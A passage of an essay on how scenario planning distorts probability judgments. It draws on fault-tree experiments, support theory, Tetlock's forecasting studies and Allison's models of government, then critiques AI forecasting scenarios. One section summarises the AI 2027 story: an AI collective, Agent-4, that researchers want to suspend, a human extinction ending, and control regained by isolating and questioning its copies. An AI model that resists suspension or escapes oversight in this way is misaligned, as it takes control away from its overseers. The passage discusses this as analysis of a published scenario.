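The same confusion can affect what people pay. Yudkowsky describes a study in which Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group would pay $7.44 to cover the whole trip, a second would pay $13.90 to cover only the flights there and back, and a third would pay $17.19 to cover only the flight home. Students would pay more for narrower cover, presumably because a bomb on a particular flight is easier to picture.

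### What happens to the causes nobody lists

An experiment about car trouble bears more directly on what scenario sets leave out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, first published in 1978. The experiment used a fault tree, a chart engineers draw to break down the possible causes of a failure. This one had six main branches for why a car won't start (the battery, the starting system, fuel, ignition, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Ninety-three students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

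Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. They should have moved the missing branches' entire share into "other", which in one version would have raised it from 7.8 failures in 100 to 46.8. Instead they put "other" at 14 and gave most of the missing share to the causes they could still see. The battery, for example, rose from 26 failures to 43.

| Who judged, and which branches they saw | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
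|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students: battery, fuel, engine | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| 26 students: starting, ignition, mischief | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| 16 mechanics: battery, fuel, engine | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh. Given the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved two and a half times as much of the missing share as the students did, though the groups were small. The mechanics still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust fully.

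A scenario set works much like a shortened tree, except that many sets have no branch for everything else. As the ferry example showed, a few detailed stories usually cover only a small part of what could happen. If readers treat the set as the students treated the diagram, they will give most of the probability of the omitted outcomes to the stories in front of them.

A warning may not prevent this. The students made the mistake even though their instructions stated that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A sentence in a foreword about future surprises is a weaker reminder, because it doesn't ask readers to assign a probability to them.

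In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Similarly, a minister who reads scenarios about three dangers might misjudge their relative importance and also underestimate the total danger. But car trouble is familiar, and a mechanic can check an estimate against hundreds of past repairs. Nobody has a similar record for the collapse of governments, so the size of the effect could be quite different there.

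Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of causes left out of a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment suggested that the general problem is failing to think of the missing causes, and that uncertainty about categories sometimes adds to it.

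### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered one account of results like these. In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. In support theory, people judge descriptions. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and a more detailed description of the same event tends to have more. The judged probability of A rather than B is

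support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

An example with invented numbers illustrates the fault-tree result. Suppose a new ship could arrive late for three reasons, and a manager's support is 3 for a strike, 2 for a steel shortage and 2 for a design fault. If the manager sees the whole list, the strike gets 3 ÷ 7, or 43 per cent. If the manager sees only "a strike" and "some other cause", and the vague phrase gets half the support of the causes it includes, its support is 2 instead of 4. The strike then rises to 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent.

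If three managers each judge a different cause against "some other cause", the theory also predicts that the strike will get 60 per cent, and the steel shortage and the design fault 2 ÷ 4.5, or 44 per cent, each. Exactly one of the three must be the cause, but the estimates add up to about 149 per cent.

Doctors make both mistakes. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. The rest had three more diagnoses on their list. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, though together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31 per cent from the first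 group and 16 per cent from the second.

Fifty-two experienced doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of just one of four outcomes for a 67-year-old man after a heart attack. The average estimates added up to 164 per cent: 14 for dying in hospital, 26 for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 for living between one and ten years, and 69 for living longer.

The doctors all knew that a patient might live more or less than ten years, so forgetfulness can't explain the second result. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute it to attention. People who know about an event may still give it too little weight while they are looking at something else. This matters for scenario sets because the writers sometimes know about the event they leave out, as the American intelligence analysts knew about pandemics.

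The doctors' four estimates add up to 164 per cent, and dividing each by 1.64 brings the total to 100. This is reasonable because the four possibilities cover every case. Rescaling the estimates for four scenarios in the same way could make them worse, because it would leave no probability for futures outside the set.

Support theory implies that when there are just two possibilities, separate estimates of each will add up to 100 per cent. This held for 149 medical students in Toronto, who gave averages of 78 per cent for survival in hospital and 21 per cent for death. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100 per cent with two possibilities. Describing something more fully usually raises its judged probability, but the theory's exact formula doesn't always hold.

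### Open-minded experts

Tetlock also ran scenario exercises in his 20-year study of experts, which he published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists considered possible futures for countries, such as the breakup of Canada, and then worked through increasingly specific versions of each. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one.

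Tetlock divided the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained most things with one big theory, while "foxes" drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes were normally the better forecasters. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the forecasts of the best foxes explained 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and those of the worst hedgehogs explained less than 7 per cent. But the foxes' scores got worse after the scenario exercises, because they took the scenarios seriously and gave too much weight to unlikely ones. The hedgehogs dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory, and their scores stayed the same.

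Econlib (2006) adds that judgement suffered most among foxes who specialised in the topic, and that the exercise generally led people to raise their probabilities for events that then did not happen. Specialists probably suffered most because they can think of a believable route to almost anything. Someone who knows Canadian politics well can name the premier, the court ruling and the referendum that would lead to a break-up, while an outsider has only a vague idea that it might happen.

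In Tetlock's study, scenario planning had no effect on the accuracy of closed-minded people and reduced the accuracy of those who were already open to other possibilities. This counts against the common recommendation of scenario planning as a cure for closed minds.

### Evidence of benefits

Other experiments are more encouraging, partly because they measured different things. Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked business students to estimate ranges for uncertain quantities, and found that working with scenarios tended to widen the ranges. He argued that the method uses one bias to offset another, because the conjunction fallacy makes unusual futures seem likelier and so counters people's overconfidence in the usual one.

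People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure of, the true value falls outside it 20 to 50 per cent of the time, instead of 2 per cent. Seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed, each giving a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of being right. None of the ranges contained the actual height.

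Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) found that people who read conflicting scenarios gave wider ranges, but that reading scenarios also tended to make people more confident in their forecasts. These results are compatible because a person can accept that many things might happen and still feel surer of understanding the situation. A planning director who only asks managers how confident they feel could therefore miss the improvement in their ranges, or mistake the extra confidence for an improvement.

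Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested decisions instead of forecasts. In their experiment, graduate students who completed a full scenario process showed less framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The process also raised the students' scores on a measure of decision quality.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) worked with transport experts who were judging long-term investments. Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. They came to favour an investment if it did well in a scenario they had worked with and to doubt it if it did badly. They also developed a preference for flexible options, which is a benefit because a flexible investment may cope with events that none of the scenarios include. But if a scenario can change an expert's opinion of a project, the organisers'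 choice of scenarios matters a great deal, because the exercise gives experts no reason to doubt a project that would fail only in a future it omits.

There is also some evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a study of forecasters who faced real questions over several years. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the project trained participants for less than an hour a year in either probability or scenario development, and considers it a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement. The scenario course taught people to question assumptions and consider best and worst cases, but it also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 per cent, which directly counters the error Tetlock found.

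### Why both sets of results can be right

The two sets of results are compatible because a range and a probability measure different things. Suppose ten unusual events could ruin a company's plan, at most one of them can happen, and each has a true chance of 2 per cent. The chance that one of them ruins the plan is then 20 per cent. Managers who have never thought about these events might give each 0.5 per cent, or 5 per cent altogether, which makes them badly overconfident.

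Now the company writes vivid scenarios about three of the ten, and the managers' estimates for those three rise to 6 per cent each. They still give the other seven 0.5 per cent each. The total comes to

3 × 6 + 7 × 0.5 = 21.5 per cent,

which is almost exactly right. Someone who measured only how much uncertainty the managers admitted would call the exercise a success. Someone who checked the individual estimates would find that the managers thought the three described events three times as likely as they really were, and the other seven a quarter as likely. If the company had written scenarios about all ten, the total would have risen to 60 per cent and the managers would have become far too nervous, as Tetlock's foxes did.

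The value of the improved total depends on how the managers use it. If they build up a cash reserve that would help in any upset, the total is what they need, and the scenarios have helped them. If they spend the money on specific defences against the three described events, they may be less prepared for the other seven than before, because less money is left.

An exaggerated probability isn't always harmful either. Under Tetlock's scoring, it is an error to give an event 6 per cent when its real chance is 2, but if the event is a disaster with a cheap precaution, the error may do almost no harm. In a study by Redelmeier and colleagues, it is hard to tell whether naming more possibilities made judgments better or worse. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and headache who had taken steroids for years to control lupus, a disease of the immune system. When the description named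 only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan. When it also named four rarer and more serious causes, 32 per cent did. The patient was the same, so at least one group's rate was wrong, but it could be the lower one.

Outside the laboratory, scenarios can distort people's judgment considerably. Slovic and colleagues recall that leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, warned of a remote risk that new organisms might escape. People first praised their sense of responsibility. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the researchers soon regretted having spoken up.

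### From a short task to a planning team

Most of these experiments took minutes, but the researchers usually gave different descriptions to otherwise similar groups, so the description must have caused the difference in the answers. Accounts from companies can't establish cause this way. The errors are not peculiar to students, since the forecasters, mechanics and doctors made them too.

A short task can't show what happens when a team argues about the same scenarios for six months. Somebody may notice that the probabilities add up to 160 per cent, or ask what else could happen. Simple prompts like these can greatly reduce errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65 per cent wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. Asking them first for the percentage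 of men over 55 cut the error rate to 31 per cent. Asking for numbers of men out of 100 cut it to 25 per cent, and doing both cut it to 11 per cent. A planning team has plenty of time for such checks, but the usual procedure doesn't require them.

Working with scenarios for a long time could also strengthen the errors. After six months with four stories, a team can recall them far more easily than anything it left out, and Russo and Kolzow found that ease of recall was the main explanation for the fault-tree effect. The team also never sees how it would have judged the same events without the stories. Tversky and Kahneman similarly observed that people in working life rarely get to compare two descriptions side by side.

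Research on real planning teams hasn't yet settled which effect is stronger. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) reviews the literature on how scenario work changes what participants think. The review found many practitioners' accounts of the results, but academic evidence on what produces them was "notably lacking".

Frith and Tapinos considered only managers who attend the workshops, but most users of a published set only read the finished scenarios. These readers miss the months of argument, including any discussion of the futures the team considered and dropped, and may spend half an hour alone with the stories. Their situation is much closer to that of the students with the shortened fault tree.

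## What is lost when a government or company is written as one mind?

A scenario has to describe what governments and companies do, and the shortest way is a sentence such as "Washington hesitates" or "the company refuses". Such a sentence describes thousands of people as a unitary actor, with one mind, one aim and full control of its parts. This keeps the story easy to follow but leaves out events that happen because people on the same side disagree, misunderstand one another or just carry on with their usual work.

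The best-known case against writing a government or company as one mind comes from a study of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the same events in three ways. He developed the argument in a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

In the rational-actor model, a government has goals, compares its options and picks the best one. An analyst using it asks why a naval blockade served American interests better than doing nothing, talking to Fidel Castro, bombing the missiles or invading Cuba. In the organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations with their own procedures. Leaders can choose only from what these organisations know how to do, and the organisations carry it out in their usual way. In the bargaining model, officials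 with different jobs and opinions compete over a decision, and the result may be nobody's first choice. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted an air strike and others wanted diplomacy, and both groups could accept a blockade as a first step.

The rational-actor model cannot produce events like the flight of 27 October, probably the most dangerous day of the crisis. An American U-2 spy plane left Alaska for the North Pole to collect air samples, which the air force used to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles took off to escort him home. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken such a plane for a nuclear bomber.

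Someone writing this crisis as a scenario would first decide what "the United States" wanted, which was to get the missiles out of Cuba without a war. No government with that aim would send a spy plane over Siberia. In the organisational model, the plane was flying because the air force routinely sampled the air near the Pole and nobody had cancelled the flight.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain a good objection. No outcome forces an analyst to accept an organisational explanation, however badly it fits a government's goals, because the analyst can always suppose that the goals or beliefs were different, for example that Washington meant to frighten Moscow. This is a real problem for historians, who know the outcome and are looking for its cause, but less of one for scenario writers, who have to choose the goals before they know the outcome.

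Historians have other complaints. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, accepts that Allison's book was influential but argues that its 1999 edition neither explains the crisis nor solves some of the original's conceptual problems. The models may therefore work better as a reminder of what to look for than as a theory. Someone who writes a government as one mind is likely to miss at least six kinds of outcome:

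- Orders that people don't carry out. Donald Trump ordered American troops out of Syria in December 2018, and his envoy James Jeffrey later admitted that officials had obscured how many were still there.
- Internal splits. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev to save the Soviet Union, and hastened its end.
- Leaks, such as Edward Snowden's disclosure of American surveillance programmes in 2013.
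- Resignations. About sixty British ministers and aides quit within three days in July 2022 and forced Boris Johnson to announce his departure.
- Reversals after elections. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice and rejoined it once.
- Accidents inside one department, such as Maultsby's flight.

### Pandemic exercises before 2020

The intelligence analysts knew about pandemics but rarely wrote stories about them, whereas health-security specialists wrote about little else. From about 2000 these specialists ran dozens of exercises in which officials, academics and business leaders responded to an invented outbreak as news of it came in. *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, Scientific American's reprint of an August 2020 review in Nature, compares these exercises with the first months of Covid-19.

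| Exercise | Invented outbreak | Trouble inside government |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Smallpox attack | Power struggles between federal and state leaders |
| Atlantic Storm, 2005 | Smallpox attack | Similar struggles |
| Clade X, 2018 | Engineered respiratory virus | Conflicting messages from federal and state leaders |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Flu brought back from China by tourists | Confusion at every level, and no clear authority for the health department to lead |
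| Event 201, 2019 | Coronavirus from Brazil | Lasting loss of faith in government |

In their exercises, the organisers anticipated travel bans that failed to stop the virus, shortages of medical equipment, misinformation and a scramble for vaccines. In Clade X, half of the infected people had few or no symptoms, so the virus spread unnoticed. The exercises also repeatedly included quarrels between the federal government and the states, so the organisers didn't treat government as a single actor.

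Yet none of the exercises explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own public-health agency. In March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped giving press briefings while the administration played down the danger. Four former CDC directors later wrote that the administration had silenced the agency and revised its guidelines.

The format probably made it easy to foresee quarrels between federal and state governments, but not a reluctant president. In Dark Winter, Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself, and the former senator Sam Nunn played the president. A real governor will defend his state without prompting, but a respected statesman who has given up two days to practise for an epidemic is unlikely to play a president who would rather not hear about it. Organisers who wanted sitting officials to attend also had good reason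 not to make the president the problem. The gap can therefore be explained without the analytical biases that Wirtz and George blamed for gaps in the intelligence reports.

The exercises also largely overlooked a failure inside one agency. The CDC began sending out test kits on 6 February, and three days later public-health laboratories were reporting that the kits didn't work. Other laboratories had their own tests, but the Food and Drug Administration wasn't ready to authorise them, and the first approvals came on 29 February. If infections doubled every four days, for example, they would have multiplied about 54 times between 6 and 29 February. Nobody wanted this delay, which happened because one agency made a faulty product and another followed its normal rules, much as in Allison's organisational model.

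Treating a country as one mind also distorted a ranking. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index graded 195 countries on more than 100 factors and put the United States first. The country had excellent laboratories and many specialists, but the ranking gave little warning that its leaders might not use them. By August 2020, about 150,000 Americans had died of Covid-19, compared with seven people in Taiwan. The American death rate was more than a thousand times Taiwan's.

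Think Global Health partly defends the planners, noting that two decades of preparedness work had stressed the need for high-level political leadership, evidence-based policy and cooperation between levels of government. But recommending leadership is different from practising for a president who won't provide it. In such an exercise, a state health director would have had to work out where to get tests without federal help, and whom the public would believe if the CDC went quiet.

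The review came out in the middle of the pandemic, which affects how the exercises look. In Clade X, a vaccine took more than 20 months. Americans began receiving COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, after a federal programme had paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The same government had failed badly at testing. A scenario that treated the United States as a single actor would have been equally misleading whether it made that actor competent or incompetent.

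### How the AI scenarios portray states and laboratories

The *AI 2027* team invented a company, OpenBrain, to represent the leading American AI companies without singling out a real one, and placed its rivals three to nine months behind. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), an alternative scenario, starts from the observation that a few companies were competing for the lead in early 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

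China is written more as a single mind. Hawks and doves in the Communist Party argue about Taiwan and about stealing OpenBrain's model, and Chinese safety researchers alarm the General Secretary. But when the General Secretary decides to nationalise AI research, the country's best researchers merge into one group within about a year. Later, the Party "orders" its leading company to adopt a method for making AI safe, and the company does so. No Chinese firm or ministry stalls, hides chips or quietly does something else.

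The American side has much more internal conflict than critics of the scenario might expect.

| Kind of outcome | In *AI 2027* | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|
| Order not carried out | Procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of AI | Small |
| Internal split | Safety researchers want to suspend the AI system Agent-4, and executives resist | Leads to the vote that decides the ending |
| Leak | A whistleblower gives a safety memo to the New York Times | Brings subpoenas and government oversight |
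| Departure of staff | Security rules push out some employees, including safety sympathisers | Small, because AI does most of the work |
| Reversal after an election | The Vice President wins in 2028, in the slowdown ending | No reversal |
| Accident in one department | An insider, perhaps unwittingly, helps spies steal a model | Intensifies the race with China |

The cabinet also disagrees about nationalising OpenBrain, and the White House drops a plan to replace the company's chief executive after employees protest. A writer who treated each government or company as a single rational actor would never include such events.

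In *AI 2027*, a committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the ending where humanity dies out, and 6–4 to slow down in the other. A story about what "America" wants could not show that two people changing their minds would reverse the result. But *AI 2027* leaves out a tie. If ten people each voted at random, the chance of a 5–5 split would be 252 in 1,024, or about 25 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for each of the 6–4 results. Real members wouldn't vote at random, but a committee this divided could easily deadlock.

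The worried researchers are also strangely passive after the vote to continue. They have "no recourse" but to hope they were wrong, even though their colleagues had stopped the White House from replacing the chief executive only weeks earlier and someone had just leaked a memo with enormous effect. Researchers who thought everyone might die would probably try resisting and leaking again.

In the slowdown ending, the President shuts down the five trailing American AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The team explain in a note that this works because the rival leaders agree not to sue and accept token payments. They had evidently considered that the leaders might resist, but the story still depends on several ambitious executives all giving up their companies without a fight.

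The AI systems are the most unified characters in AI 2027. By late 2027, when employees say that "Agent-4" thinks or does something, they mean the whole collective of 300,000 copies. In the slowdown ending, humans break up this unity by cutting the copies off from their shared memory and questioning isolated versions, which contradict one another. AI 2027 therefore treats internal coordination as something that can fail, and humanity survives in this ending partly because it does.

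In "The Project", section IV of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner expects the American government to "wake from its slumber" and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He predicts that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will pay trillions for chips and power, and democratic countries will form a coalition. He admits that Washington is dysfunctional and will be late and clumsy, and recalls that American officials ignored a British report on the atomic bomb for months in 1941. But in his account dysfunction only delays the project, and doesn't lead to a different project, two competing ones or none.

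Aschenbrenner's main modern example is Covid-19. In early March 2020 almost nobody in authority took it seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. The spending supports his argument, but the shutdown supports it less well. Governors ordered most of it, several states never told everyone to stay at home, and by April the White House was arguing with some governors.

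Aschenbrenner treats China similarly in the Situational Awareness chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he asks what happens once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He allows that Beijing might be incompetent or might stifle AI with regulation, but wouldn't count on it. Planning for a competent opponent is sensible if the danger is a capable rival, but assuming competence hides the danger of an accident in a badly run laboratory.

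Companies write this way too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two scenarios for 2028 in which America and its allies compete with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the *AI 2027* team's sequel has the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Any such deal would have to last through at least the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) adds that the team wants to spread power across more companies and countries, which would give a later scenario more actors to track.

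### Disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. By 22 November Altman had agreed to return and most of the board members were leaving.

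If OpenAI were a single mind, it would have had to change its view of its own leader twice in five days, first to dismiss Sam Altman and then to reinstate him. The bargaining model easily explains the episode. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them, and that mattered more. Anyone counting on the board to stop a dangerous project learned that its formal power was weaker than it looked. Aschenbrenner drew this lesson in 2024, writing that special governance structures at AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested".

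The scene in *AI 2027* where employees save their chief executive closely resembles this episode. It deserves only limited credit as foresight, because the team wrote it afterwards, but it shows that writers who have seen an institution divide can portray this in a story.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. People are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

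This dispute resembles the one over Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, but it came a year earlier than in the story. *AI 2027* included worried researchers, a strong model that the public can't use, executives under commercial pressure and insiders who talk to the press. The real dispute involves two companies at once, and some leaders have publicly sided with the worried researchers. Altman promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. In the story, by contrast, the chief executive pretends to be neutral and steers the committee towards continuing at almost full speed.

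Mills' account doesn't show how common these views are. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The companies' replies also differ from what some of the sources fear. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if that hurt it. Even without an exact count, we can see that the answer to a question such as "will Anthropic release its strongest model?" depends partly on who wins an argument inside Anthropic.

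### When one mind is enough

The best defence of treating a government or company as a single actor is that it is simple and often gives the right answer. A story that follows every faction in two governments and six companies soon becomes hard to read or check. Competition can also make internal differences unimportant. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a market selects the firms that make profits, whatever their managers intended. An outsider can then predict how the surviving firms will behave without knowing how they make decisions.

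Aschenbrenner's argument about the race with China has the same structure. Americans could spend six months on safety if they had a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead they would "almost certainly race", whatever individual researchers preferred. In *AI 2027*, "DeepCent is just two months behind" is likewise the main argument against the safety team.

OpenAI's history gives this defence some support. Someone who predicted in 2022 that the company would keep building more powerful models and selling access to them was right before, during and after the board crisis. The crisis changed who was in charge and who could restrain the chief executive, but hardly changed the company's direction.

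The single-actor model therefore works best for predicting a general direction over several years, when rivals quickly punish anyone who departs from it and the people inside the government or company agree on what counts as winning. It works badly for predicting a date, a close vote or who will be in charge next month. It works less well for governments than for firms, because a badly run country rarely ceases to exist. In 2020 every government faced strong pressure from the same virus, yet Taiwan and the United States responded very differently.

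Pressure can also push a company in more than one direction. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers wanted Altman back, and competition for scarce researchers decided the dispute because a rival employer was ready to hire nearly all of them. If hundreds of researchers threatened to leave unless their company stopped training a model, the same competition would push it to slow down. That threat gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can do without its safety sympathisers because AI systems already do most of their work. When a company needs fewer people, fewer can block a decision by refusing to work on it, so its leaders may come closer to the full control that scenario writers have assumed.

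## Why do sets leave out dull outcomes, and sometimes dramatic ones?

Critics say that people who write stories leave out mundane outcomes, such as delay, partial success, compromise, error or little change. They also say that governments and modelling teams leave out sudden breaks. Both complaints may be fair, since the two groups write different sets and have different reasons for what they leave out.

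A mundane outcome can upset a plan as easily as a dramatic one. British businesses spent early 2019 preparing for Britain to leave the European Union on 29 March, with or without a trade deal. BMW moved the annual shutdown of its Mini factory in Oxford from the summer to April, so that the plant would be idle if parts got stuck at the border. Britain then postponed its departure three times and left in January 2020, so the factory closed in April even though the disruption BMW had planned for hadn't happened.

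### Why a dull future rarely gets a story

When a set has only four stories, it is hard to justify using one for a future in which little happens. Managers pay for a scenario workshop to hear something they haven't already thought of. A story in which the project slips by two years and both sides settle for half of what they wanted sounds like ordinary business and seems to need no new plan.

The best argument for including a dull future is that it is likely, but scenario planners traditionally don't consider likelihood. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire uses ideas from the economist G. L. S. Shackle to defend their use of plausibility instead of probability and their focus on extreme outcomes. If plausibility is the only test, a future with a 40 per cent chance has no advantage over one with a 4 per cent chance, because both are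 plausible. The less likely one is usually more interesting to read, so the good-story bias can lead planners to choose it.

The two-axis matrix makes this worse when writers describe the far ends of each axis, as they often do to keep the stories distinct. Suppose a port authority uses trade growth as one axis and the spread of automation as the other. Each has a 25 per cent chance of being low, a 50 per cent chance of being middling and a 25 per cent chance of being high. If the two are independent, the chance that both are either low or high is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of futures, at least one is middling, and none of the four stories describes that.

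Some planners do include continuity in their scenarios. Kahn and Wiener had their Standard World, and Shell's 1972 set had a scenario in which everybody muddled through, though Shell included it largely to make managers question it.

### How often does little change?

How much it matters to leave out a dull story depends on how often things stay much the same. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides unusually long-range evidence. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and well-educated generalists estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated how likely national borders were to change, including through successful secessions, over the same periods. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

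The researchers picked candidates that looked risky. Their nuclear list included countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one or could plausibly start one. Their border list included disputes and separatist movements that an attentive newspaper reader could have named. Even so, only 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions ended in a change within 25 years. The five nuclear cases involved three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years and India only once.

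Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast for an event that happened would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The researchers compared people's scores with those from two simple rules. One was to predict no change every time. The other was to give the true frequency of change every time, which nobody could have known in advance.

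| Average error over 25 years | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always give the true frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Predicting no change would have been right for 88 per cent of the nuclear questions and 78 per cent of the border questions, but it scored worst because it missed every country that changed. The nuclear specialists were good at spotting these countries. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the declarations that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. The border specialists did no better than generalists. Over five years, when hardly anything happened, predicting no change did as well as the specialists on nuclear questions and slightly better than the generalists.

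For variables that move this slowly, a planner who builds each of four stories around a different change is betting against the usual result four times. But a story in which nothing changes anywhere would be a poor guide too. Suppose a foreign ministry watches ten borders, each with a 22.5 per cent chance of changing within 25 years, as in the study. If the borders are independent, the chance that all ten stay put is

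0.775¹⁰ ≈ 8 per cent.

The chance that between one and three of the borders change is about 75 per cent. The ministry should mostly expect a few borders to move and the rest to stay where they are, but a set of four scenarios could easily leave that outcome out. Real borders aren't independent, since one war can move several, but that doesn't make scenarios where every border moves or none does typical.

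The study can't show that most things stay the same, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose variables with a low rate of change, between 5 and 25 per cent over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance. They admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The groups were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Planners can still follow the study's practice of asking how often something has changed before, but they can't take the answer from the study.

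### Why official sets leave out breaks

Eleven of the 22 scenario studies in the comparison mentioned earlier included a sudden break, or discontinuity, but none of the model-based ones did. Philip van Notten and two colleagues published the comparison in 2005 as "The Future Shocks". According to the European Environment Agency, seven of the eleven studies aimed to raise awareness, and the other four aimed to show readers where they could influence the future.

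The result for models is stronger evidence the more model-based studies there were. If any study has an even chance of including a break, two model-based studies would both lack one by luck 25 per cent of the time, but eight would all lack one only 0.4 per cent of the time. The other half of the finding is easier to interpret. Eleven of the 22 studies had no break, although breaks are common in history. Van Notten points out in his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall* (2005), that few Europeans 25 years earlier would have predicted the collapse of communism, German reunification, the wars in Yugoslavia or a single currency.

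Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, call the preference for gradual change the "continuity bias". Paul Raskin founded the Tellus Institute, which studies sustainability, and Rob Swart had co-edited the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000, so they were criticising their own field. They suggest that the bias arises because analysts may come under political pressure to stay within the outcomes that decision-makers will accept, and because the analysts' models are fitted to gradual past trends.

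Suppose a country's energy use has risen by 0.6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income over the past forty years. A modeller who enters income growth of 1, 2 and 3 per cent a year gets growth in energy use of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 per cent. The three lines spread apart and look like a range of futures, but they are all smooth because the modeller keeps the 0.6 fixed. A revolution or a financial collapse might change that number, but the modeller has no data from after such an event to estimate a new one.

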